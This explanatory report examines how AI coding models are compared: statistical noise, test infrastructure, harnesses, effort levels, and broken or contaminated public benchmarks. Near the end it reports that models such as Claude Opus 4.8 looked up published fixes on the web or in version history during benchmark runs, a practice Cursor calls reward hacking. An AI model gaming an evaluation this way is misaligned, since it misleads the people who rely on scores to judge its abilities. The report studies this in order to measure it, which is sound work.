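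*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants were assigned to hear either that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty of their word puzzles or that they would get no help. The supposed help raised people's ratings of performance but had no significant effect on their error rate. A programmer who expects a lot from a model may likewise rate its code too highly, but those expectations won't change whether the code passes its tests.

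Novelty can have a similar effect, because testers see a model's best work before they have had time to notice its habitual mistakes. For example, Amp's *Gemini 3 Pro* recounts that within a few days in November 2025, the company's Slack had more ecstatic messages about Google's Gemini 3 than about any earlier model. Amp made Gemini 3 its assistant's main model, replacing Claude for the first time, but switched to Claude Opus 4.5 about a week later. Amp explained that what its staff had experienced as rough edges had become frustrating and costly behavior for users. It put Gemini's "off-the-rails cost", apparently the share of spending on work that went wrong, at 17.8%, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4% for Opus 4.5.

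Relying more on test scores might not have prevented this, since Gemini scored 53.7% on Amp's internal suite and Sonnet only 37.1%. Amp changed its procedure and let users try Opus 4.5 for two days before making it the main model. Amp's *Try Claude Opus 4.5 With Us* also cautions that a model may perform differently in early access than after release. Reviewers outside these companies have even less information. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* calls release day the worst day to review a model, because the reviewer doesn't yet know so much about it.

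### How well developers judge their own speed

Many hands-on verdicts are based on a feeling that work went faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared that feeling with measured time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and had each of them list real tasks that needed doing. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

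The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

**change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1**

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The slowdown has probably since turned into a speedup. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI.

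The evidence that people misjudge the effect has held up better, though it comes mainly from those 16 programmers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

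All these people were comparing work with AI to work without it, and many of them had to imagine the work without it. Comparing two models may be easier if the tester can see both results. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) argues that people are much better at spotting differences between two outputs than at judging one alone.

### Hiding the model's name

Paired voting uses this ability and can also hide the models' names. On Code Arena, a public website run by the company Arena, a user might ask for a text editor with a dark mode. Two models each build one, and the user tries both and votes. Users judge whether the app works, how easy it is to use and how closely it matches the request. Arena records every step, publishes confidence intervals, and checks whether changes to its website alter how people vote.

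These users usually start projects from scratch, whereas most professional programmers work on existing code. In January 2026 Cognition therefore added paired voting to its code editor, Windsurf. Two models worked on the user's own project, and the user picked the better result. According to Windsurf's documentation, the editor hid the models' names until after the vote only if it had chosen the models at random from a group. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* quotes the company's chief technology officer as saying that there is usually "so much confirmation bias" in opinions about which models are best.

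Windsurf's users could see which model was faster and could vote for the first result as soon as it seemed good enough, whereas web arenas hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready. In Windsurf's votes, Gemini 3 Pro did better at low effort than at high, and the small, fast Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. These votes measure which model people prefer to work with, which may not be the one that writes better code.

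The first results came after a week and 40,000 votes. By the final table, in Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), Haiku's lead over GPT-5.2 had shrunk to four points, with margins of error of 30 and 18, so the two were effectively tied. The points are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model leads another by d points, the usual formula for the share of votes it should win is:

**expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

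Claude Opus 4.6 finished first, 17 points ahead of Opus 4.5 and 187 ahead of the last-place model. By this formula, it would win about 52% of votes against Opus 4.5 and 75% against the last-place model. Because even the last-place model would win about one comparison in four against the best, a verdict based on a handful of tasks is unreliable.

Providers can still choose which results to publish when voters can't see model names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few providers could test several private versions of a model on Arena's older chat leaderboard and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The Elo formula predicts that a model with a 100-point lead will win 64% of votes against its rival, even if the lead comes only from this selection and the two models are equally good.

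Providers can also release a model under a code name. In April 2025, OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to many companies' models, offered all its users a model called Quasar Alpha before its public release (OpenRouter, 2025). It was free, and OpenRouter logged every prompt and answer for itself and the unnamed lab. NDTV explains that companies do this to get feedback unaffected by expectations about the brand, and to protect their reputation if the model goes wrong. Error messages can reveal the provider, and Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* describes how this coding tool rewrote them into a standard form.

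Users will still try to guess a hidden model's identity. When a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, one tester compared nine of its technical traits with those of known models. According to SiliconANGLE, six matched GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, including all four related to how the model splits text into tokens. tbreak reported another analysis that pointed to Microsoft and ruled out the leading Chinese labs. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. Users may not need technical clues. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked models for one-word answers to questions such as naming a bird or a dessert. Ten well-chosen questions, asked twice each, identified the right model from a known group about 81% of the time.

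The Next Web reports that the coding tool OpenCode offered Ox Alpha free for a week with almost no limits, and that Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive". Even users who didn't know who made the model knew that it was new and free. They usually saw only its answer, so they were comparing it with their memory of other models. In a paired vote, they would have seen two answers side by side without knowing which came from the new model.

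## How much a score moves when the model stays the same

In the invented suite of 250 runs, model A passed ten more than model B, a lead of 72% to 68%. Before attributing this four-point lead to the model itself, the developer needs to know how much a score can change by chance, and how much further the test machine, the harness and the effort level can change it.

### What chance can do

One way to think about a suite is as a sample from the much larger pool of jobs that programmers might give a model. Suppose a model would solve a share p of that pool, and the suite has n independent tasks, each run once. The standard error measures how far the score typically falls from p:

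**standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For a model with a true success rate of 65%, the standard error on a 100-task test is 4.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 56% and 74%. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

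A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. If the models took different tasks, or if only their averages are known, the errors combine like this:

**standard error of the gap = √(A's standard error² + B's standard error²)**

With 100 tasks each and rates near 65%, that comes to 6.7 points, so a five-point lead means very little.

To work out how many tasks would be enough, a tester first has to decide which mistakes to tolerate. The usual choice is a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equal models, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, known as 80% power. These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the next formula. If the true rates are 65% and 70%, each model needs:

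**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400 tasks**

Few private suites are close to that size. Cognition's largest set has 150 tasks and Fullscript's has 36. With 150 tasks run once each, the same calculation gives a minimum detectable gap of about 15 points.

Testers can compare two models more reliably by giving both the same tasks and counting only those that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose A passes 70 tasks out of 100 and B passes 65, with 10 tasks that only A passes and 5 that only B passes. A fair coin tossed 15 times would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so A's lead is weak evidence that it is better. If the same five-point lead came from five tasks that only A passed and none that only B passed, the evidence would be stronger, because five tosses would all land the same way only about 6% of the time.

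Pairing helps because models tend to fail the same tasks. If their successes were independent, two models with true rates of 65% and 70% would disagree on 44% of tasks, and pairing would not help. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified and found that two models in the same harness typically disagreed on 26% of its 45 hardest tasks. At that rate, a paired test needs about 800 tasks to detect a five-point gap. A developer can always run a paired test on its own suite, but someone reading a leaderboard that lists only averages cannot.

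### Running the same test again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores change when the tester changes nothing. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token.) They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored 21.4% in one round and 26.4% in another. A developer who edited the prompt between those two rounds might have mistaken the five-point difference for an improvement.

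Runs can still differ when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the model always pick the token it calculates as most likely. Rounding errors vary with how the server groups requests and divides the calculations among its chips, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Every later token then depends on the changed one. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and passed.

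For a typical amount of this variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine rounds per model, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 rounds, or 18,000 runs per model. These numbers apply only to comparing models on those particular 500 tasks. The models were also much weaker than today's best. Claude Opus 5.5 may be steadier. In Liu and Han's three rounds on the 45 hardest tasks, it passed 36, 37 and 36.

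Small testers run into the same problem at launch. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), published the day after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, reports the model's results on 21 tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, with three runs of each. Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs, the same as Claude Opus 5 and one more than Fable 5. Kryukov and Petrov add that the model had completed about 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky" in the official ones. At that rate it would have passed about 60 of 63 runs, a difference of two, and the preliminary score could just as well have been good luck. They were right to keep the official score, because testers who choose the more believable round after seeing both let their expectations influence the result.

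Kryukov and Petrov also tested one model twice, first as Ox Alpha and later under its real name, GLM 5.3 Flash. It passed 52 of 63 runs both times. That is reassuring, although equal totals can come from passing different tasks. When Liu and Han repeated their 45 hard tasks with nothing changed, typically 13% of the tasks had a different outcome, and most of those changes canceled out in the total.

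### Ten tasks and 640 runs

Running each task more often makes up for a suite's small size less than it seems to, as the benchmark in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) illustrates. Specific Labs licensed private production code from companies and used it for ten tasks. In one of them, a billing service is sending out every invoice without tax. The model has to apply each business's own tax arrangement, respect exemptions, get some rates from an outside service, and report each sale to that service after the customer pays.

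The company tested eight combinations of model and harness and ran each task eight times per combination, for 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, passing 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 27 (33.8%), and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 13 (16.2%).

If Fable 5.1's 80 runs were independent, the standard error of its score would be √(0.388 × 0.612 ÷ 80), or about 5 points. But eight attempts at the tax task reveal a lot about that task and very little about how the model would handle, say, a booking system. At the other extreme, all eight runs of a task would always agree. The repeats would then add no information, n would be 10, and the standard error would be about 15 points. The true value lies between these limits. If K is the number of runs per task, Miller's analysis gives:

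**standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n)**

Repeats reduce only the second part. The data from Bjarnason and colleagues give a rough idea of how large each part is. For one model that scored about 34%, the scores of repeated rounds had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the simple formula gives a total error of 2.1 points for 500 tasks. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so about half of the variance came from the runs and half from the tasks. If the same split held for Real-SWE, different ways of spending the runs would give these errors:

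| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 12 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 11 points |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 9 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5 points |

Running the ten tasks 100 times each would cost more than twelve times as much and barely make the scores more precise. Adding ten tasks without increasing the number of runs would help much more. However, writing a good task may cost far more than running it, and ten tasks from real private products could be a better test for a company with similar software than hundreds of small repairs to public code. But Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which would do better on another company's work. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise, but would still rest on only ten differences.

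Evaluation software may count repeated runs of the same task as if they were independent. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a programming library for comparing models, warns that this understates the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Treating related tasks as independent can also understate the standard error. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Tasks from the same codebase can overlap in a similar way. If nearly all of a suite comes from one company's code, as much of Cursor's does, the results can't show how scores vary between companies.

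Larger tests can separate some models but not others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The next model scored 46.5%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports margins of error of about six points for its launch-week results. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, a gap too large to be luck. The next three models were within a point of one another, so their scores don't show which is better.

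### The test machine

The formulas so far assume that every run takes place under the same conditions. Engineers at Anthropic discovered that their conditions differed from those behind the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard when their scores didn't match it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the difference to memory and processor limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded these amounts even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed them briefly.

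The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of runs failed because of the infrastructure. At three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the model's score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

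Beyond that point, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Between the triple allowance and no limit, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. With little memory, the installation crashes before the model has written any code. Other models do the mathematics with the programming language's built-in tools and never reach the limit. A memory limit can therefore change which of two models scores higher, even if both run on identical machines.

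The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the most generous, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a hundred such experiments. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score there by 1.54 points, across 227 tasks with ten runs each. The engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but they did not measure this.

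Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. The advice matters most when different people submitted the scores. A developer who tests both models on the same machines avoids many of the differences in setup. A gap above 3 points may still be chance, because scores also vary from sampling error. A 65% pass rate on a single round of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks has a standard error of 5 points.

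The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, including an eight-hour limit for every task. Testers must rerun their models when the first part of the benchmark's version number changes, but only need to regrade the stored results when the second part changes. Such warnings are useful because changes to the tasks can change a model's score. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1 of Cursor's suite, 56.1% on version 3.2 and 27.7% on version 4.0 as the tasks changed.

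Internet access can affect a score more than memory does. The models had internet access in Liu and Han's early rounds, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of runs. The researchers discarded those results and removed the access.

### The harness and the wording of the request

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters, partly because many of their experiments are small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. Each model ran each task once in each harness. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

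| Harness | Pass rate with Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate with MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% (34–62%) | 38% (24–52%) | 28,142 |
| OpenCode | 50% (36–64%) | 46% (32–60%) | 1,147,740 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% (36–64%) | 46% (32–60%) | 841,201 |

The largest difference was with MiniMax, where Goose scored 8 points below OpenCode. In a task-by-task comparison, the interval for that difference ran from 18 points behind to no difference. With Qwen, Goose was 2 points behind, and the interval ran from 12 points behind to 8 ahead. These results are consistent with the harness having anywhere from no effect on the pass rate to a large one.

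The roughly fortyfold difference in tokens is far too large to be chance. Vats and Golev name differences in how the harnesses count tokens as one likely contributor. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that resends the instructions and the conversation at every step.

Liu and Han repeated tests with the same harness, a control that experiments comparing harnesses usually lack. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the test without changing anything. On 445 easier tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in favor of mini-SWE-agent to 1.2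 in favor of Claude Code.

The results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single round of testing can produce an apparent harness effect by chance. In the first round on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds combined, its lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

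Some combinations of model and harness did make a real difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is that Claude Code asks the model to continue when a response hits the length limit, but OpenCode does not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and all but one of them failed. On the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

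Cost varied more consistently than pass rate. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in pass rate. This may also explain why Cursor's engineers see more mistakes when a model has to use an unfamiliar editing tool. A model can often correct a failed edit, in which case the mistake adds steps without changing the final result.

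Epoch AI reports larger effects on SWE-bench Verified, where switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It adds that the choice of harness affects weaker models more, so the effect may be shrinking as models improve. Some reported differences come from poor connections between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

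The connection to the model's server also affects the score, especially on launch day. Epoch AI ran several openly available models through different companies' servers and found that some servers returned errors or cut answers short. The problems were worse for GLM-4.6, then new, than for the established Qwen3. If a tester counts a server error as a failed task, a new model can score low because of faults that are gone a week later.

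Wording can change a score even when the task stays the same. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Real-SWE, rewrote the requests for 381 tasks from the SWE-bench family in several ways. Most real users describe only the problem, while benchmark requests usually include much more. Realistic requests lowered the pass rate by an average of 6.4 points across seven models and sometimes changed the models' ranking. Most of the drop came from missing information, especially when the request left out what the program should do and why. Casual language had little effect. A developer whose users write "fix the export" should therefore include such prompts in its test suite, because a ranking based on careful bug reports may not hold for those users.

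### Paying for more reasoning

The effort level can move a score further than most of these differences, at a price. Cursor reports these results for Claude Fable 5 in version 3.1 of CursorBench:

| Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.2% | $5.70 | 18,882 |
| Medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | 28,507 |
| High | 70.6% | $10.81 | 37,173 |
| Extra High | 72.0% | $13.74 | 48,754 |
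| Max | 72.9% | $18.02 | 63,842 |

The first step up, from Low to Medium, adds 5.6 points for $2.57. The last step adds 0.9 points for $4.28, and Cursor cautions that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. If we read the score as the share of tasks done properly, moving from Low to Medium costs about $46 for each additional success, and moving from Low to Max costs about $142. Medium is good value if a failed attempt wastes an hour of an engineer's time, but Max is worth the money only if a failure costs more than that.

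Other models are more sensitive to effort. On the same suite, GPT-5.5 went from 48.8% at Low to 64.3% at Extra High, its highest listed level, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 48.3% at Low to 64.8% at Max. But more effort doesn't always raise the score. In version 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0% at both High and Extra High, while the cost per task rose from $3.97 to $6.98.

### Which comparison is fair?

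A tester can give every model the same settings. Only the model then changes, so other people can repeat the test and the tester has less room to favor one model. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models. But effort levels with the same name are not equivalent. At High on CursorBench 3.1, GPT-5.5 used 13,329 tokens per task and Fable 5 used 37,173. Testing every model at its default effort level reflects how many people use it, since they never change the setting. However, a provider could then move up the ranking just by raising the default.

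Another answer is to compare models at equal cost, which is closer to the choice a buyer faces. For about $4.40 per task, GPT-5.5 at Extra High scored 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at High scored 58.4%. Fable 5 isn't available at that price, since even its Low setting costs $5.70. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scored 63.2% for $0.55. The weakness of this method is that companies set prices for business reasons and can change them overnight, and Cursor itself sets the price of Composer. Cursor has recalculated its cost figures several times after price changes, though the models' answers stayed the same.

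The third option is to run each model in its best setup. This suits tests of what a model can achieve, because a provider's own harness may bring out abilities that a common one misses. Specific Labs uses the providers' own harnesses where it can, reasoning that engineers in companies work that way. However, it is hard to know when to stop looking for a better setup. As with Cognition's choice of each model's best effort level, a model with more configurations has an advantage, and the tester may end up tuning the harness to the test. The score also still depends on both the harness and the model.

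The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on an index that combines three coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code scored 67, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort in Codex scored 65, and Composer 2.5 in Cursor's harness scored 63. When Opus and GPT-5.5 also ran in Cursor's harness, Composer beat both. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus in Claude Code.

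A developer deciding which models to offer in its own assistant has the easiest choice, because it can test every model in its own harness at several effort levels and plot the scores against cost. To claim that one model is simply better at programming, someone needs a lead that holds in more than one kind of comparison. In CursorBench 3.1, Fable 5 at Medium outscored every other model at any effort level, though at 15 times the cost of Composer 2.5. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is much less certain. GPT-5.5 leads by 6.5 points when both run at Medium and by 3.2 at High, but trails by half a point when each runs at its highest listed level.

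## How private results compare with published benchmarks

Even when a developer has allowed for chance and setup, its ranking of models may differ from published ones. BestHub's *Cursor's Own Large-Model Benchmark Shakes Up SWE-bench Rankings* compares six models' scores on SWE-bench and CursorBench. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are almost level on SWE-bench, at 80.9% and 80.8%, but ten points apart on CursorBench, at 48.4% and 58.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 2.4 points higher than Cursor's own Composer 1.5 on SWE-bench but 6.3 points lower on CursorBench. Other readings of Cursor's charts give different figures for some of these models, but Jain also reports that the best models have similar scores on public benchmarks and more varied ones on Cursor's suite. Cursor and Cognition both argue that their own suites are better tests. Their criticism of public benchmarks is well supported, but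 the evidence that private suites are better is much weaker.

### What developers object to

One objection is that public tasks are too narrow. Jain says that most public benchmarks for software engineering are made up of bug fixes, and that Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position. How much this matters depends on the reader's own work, and a company whose engineers mostly repair old Python code would lose little by relying on SWE-bench.

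Another objection is that the prompts tell the model too much. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the model must build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks. The prompt lists the features to leave out, describes both stages of the hidden grading and sets a minimum speedup of 5,000 times. The model has to be very good at programming, but it doesn't have to work out what the user wants. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* argues that a task with a long description and a short solution mostly tests whether the model can follow a precise specification. CursorBench tasks, by contrast, have short descriptions and long solutions.

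The third objection is that graders reject good work, usually because the prompt says too little. This and the second objection can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. A vague prompt is fine if the grader accepts any reasonable solution, but a grader may reject good work if it enforces requirements the prompt leaves out. SWE-bench is prone to this because it takes its prompts and tests from a project's history, where one person wrote the issue for colleagues who knew the code and another wrote the tests for one particular fix.

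The last objection is contamination. The tasks and their solutions have been on the public web for years, so models may have been trained on them. The best evidence on both grading and contamination comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

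They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the prompt didn't mention. For example, one task is to write a tool that reads type hints (notes in the code on what kind of data a function expects), and its tests load a function called `get_annotation`. The prompt doesn't mention that name, so a working solution fails if it calls the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One prompt describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

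The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were hard to pass. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could legitimately gain only about three more percentage points.

Some models had nevertheless passed tasks that looked almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

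OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its exact fix from the task's ID number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 also recalled a fix. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and had people review the published examples. Those examples leave little doubt that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or how many tasks each model remembered.

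OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The reviewers saw only flagged tasks, which may have led them to expect faults. Some of the 445 unflagged tasks may also be broken, since they did not get the same scrutiny.

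If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. A model may also pass a broken task by guessing what a strict test requires, remembering the fix from training, or finding it during the run.

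### Looking up the fix

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In June 2026, Cursor published a measurement of how much such copying raises scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, one for each public task. The auditor wasn't told which runs had passed. In 57% of them, it judged that the model had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost exactly, and in 9%, that the model had taken the fix from the version history supplied with the task.

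Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter setup. It deleted the version history before each run and blocked internet access, except to the registries from which programs download packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard setup | Strict setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
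| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The auditor classed 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as retrieved, which is about 55 of its 87 points. But the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked the sources, so Opus could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the published fix. The 63% figure therefore makes the score seem more inflated than it was.

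The drop is only an estimate of the inflation. The strict setup blocks documentation that an honest programmer would use, which could lower a score unfairly. It may also still allow some copying, because a package registry can hold a later release that contains the fix. Jain adds that the amount of copying depends on the prompt, and that models tried it more often when told to keep working without stopping. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed the later history from their task files, but Cursor was using older copies.

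Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes private tasks as better, as Jain does in the same post. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop in the study, which the company is unlikely to have arranged. Liu and Han's discarded runs, in which two other companies' models downloaded the published fix most of the time, also support the result. Copying seems to be increasing too. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, lost less than a point on either benchmark, although OpenAI's models showed no similar increase.

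Looking for an existing fix is good practice in ordinary work. It makes a benchmark score unreliable only because a user's next bug won't have a published fix.

Private tasks avoid most of this, but they can leak. The training-data advantage that Cursor disclosed for Grok 4.5 came from an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which Cursor says was included by accident. It says the effect on the score is unclear and that it has removed the data for future models. Grok 4.5 was a joint product of Cursor and SpaceXAI, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). At High effort it scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, level with Claude Opus 5 at High, and cost $1.51 per task against $3.91. Because the leak may have raised Grok 4.5's score, readers can't tell how much better value it really is.

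### Separation and validity

Cursor and Cognition both point to separation, meaning how far apart a test scores different models. If ten models all score between 78% and 81%, the test is little help in choosing one. But a test can separate models without being valid, meaning that it measures what the reader wants to know. Suppose two models each correctly solve 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader rejects half of the second model's solutions because that model chose its own function names. The models will score 60% and 30%. Rerunning the test will produce the same gap, and adding tasks will make the gap look more certain.

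Jain gives Cursor's SWE-bench Multilingual results for 18 combinations of model and effort level. The highest and lowest scores were 15.9 points apart in the standard setup and 10.4 points apart in the strict setup, which made it harder for models to look up the fixes. The gap shrank by about a third, and Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last. On SWE-bench Pro, however, Opus 4.8's lead over Composer grew from 12.4 points to 19 in the strict setup.

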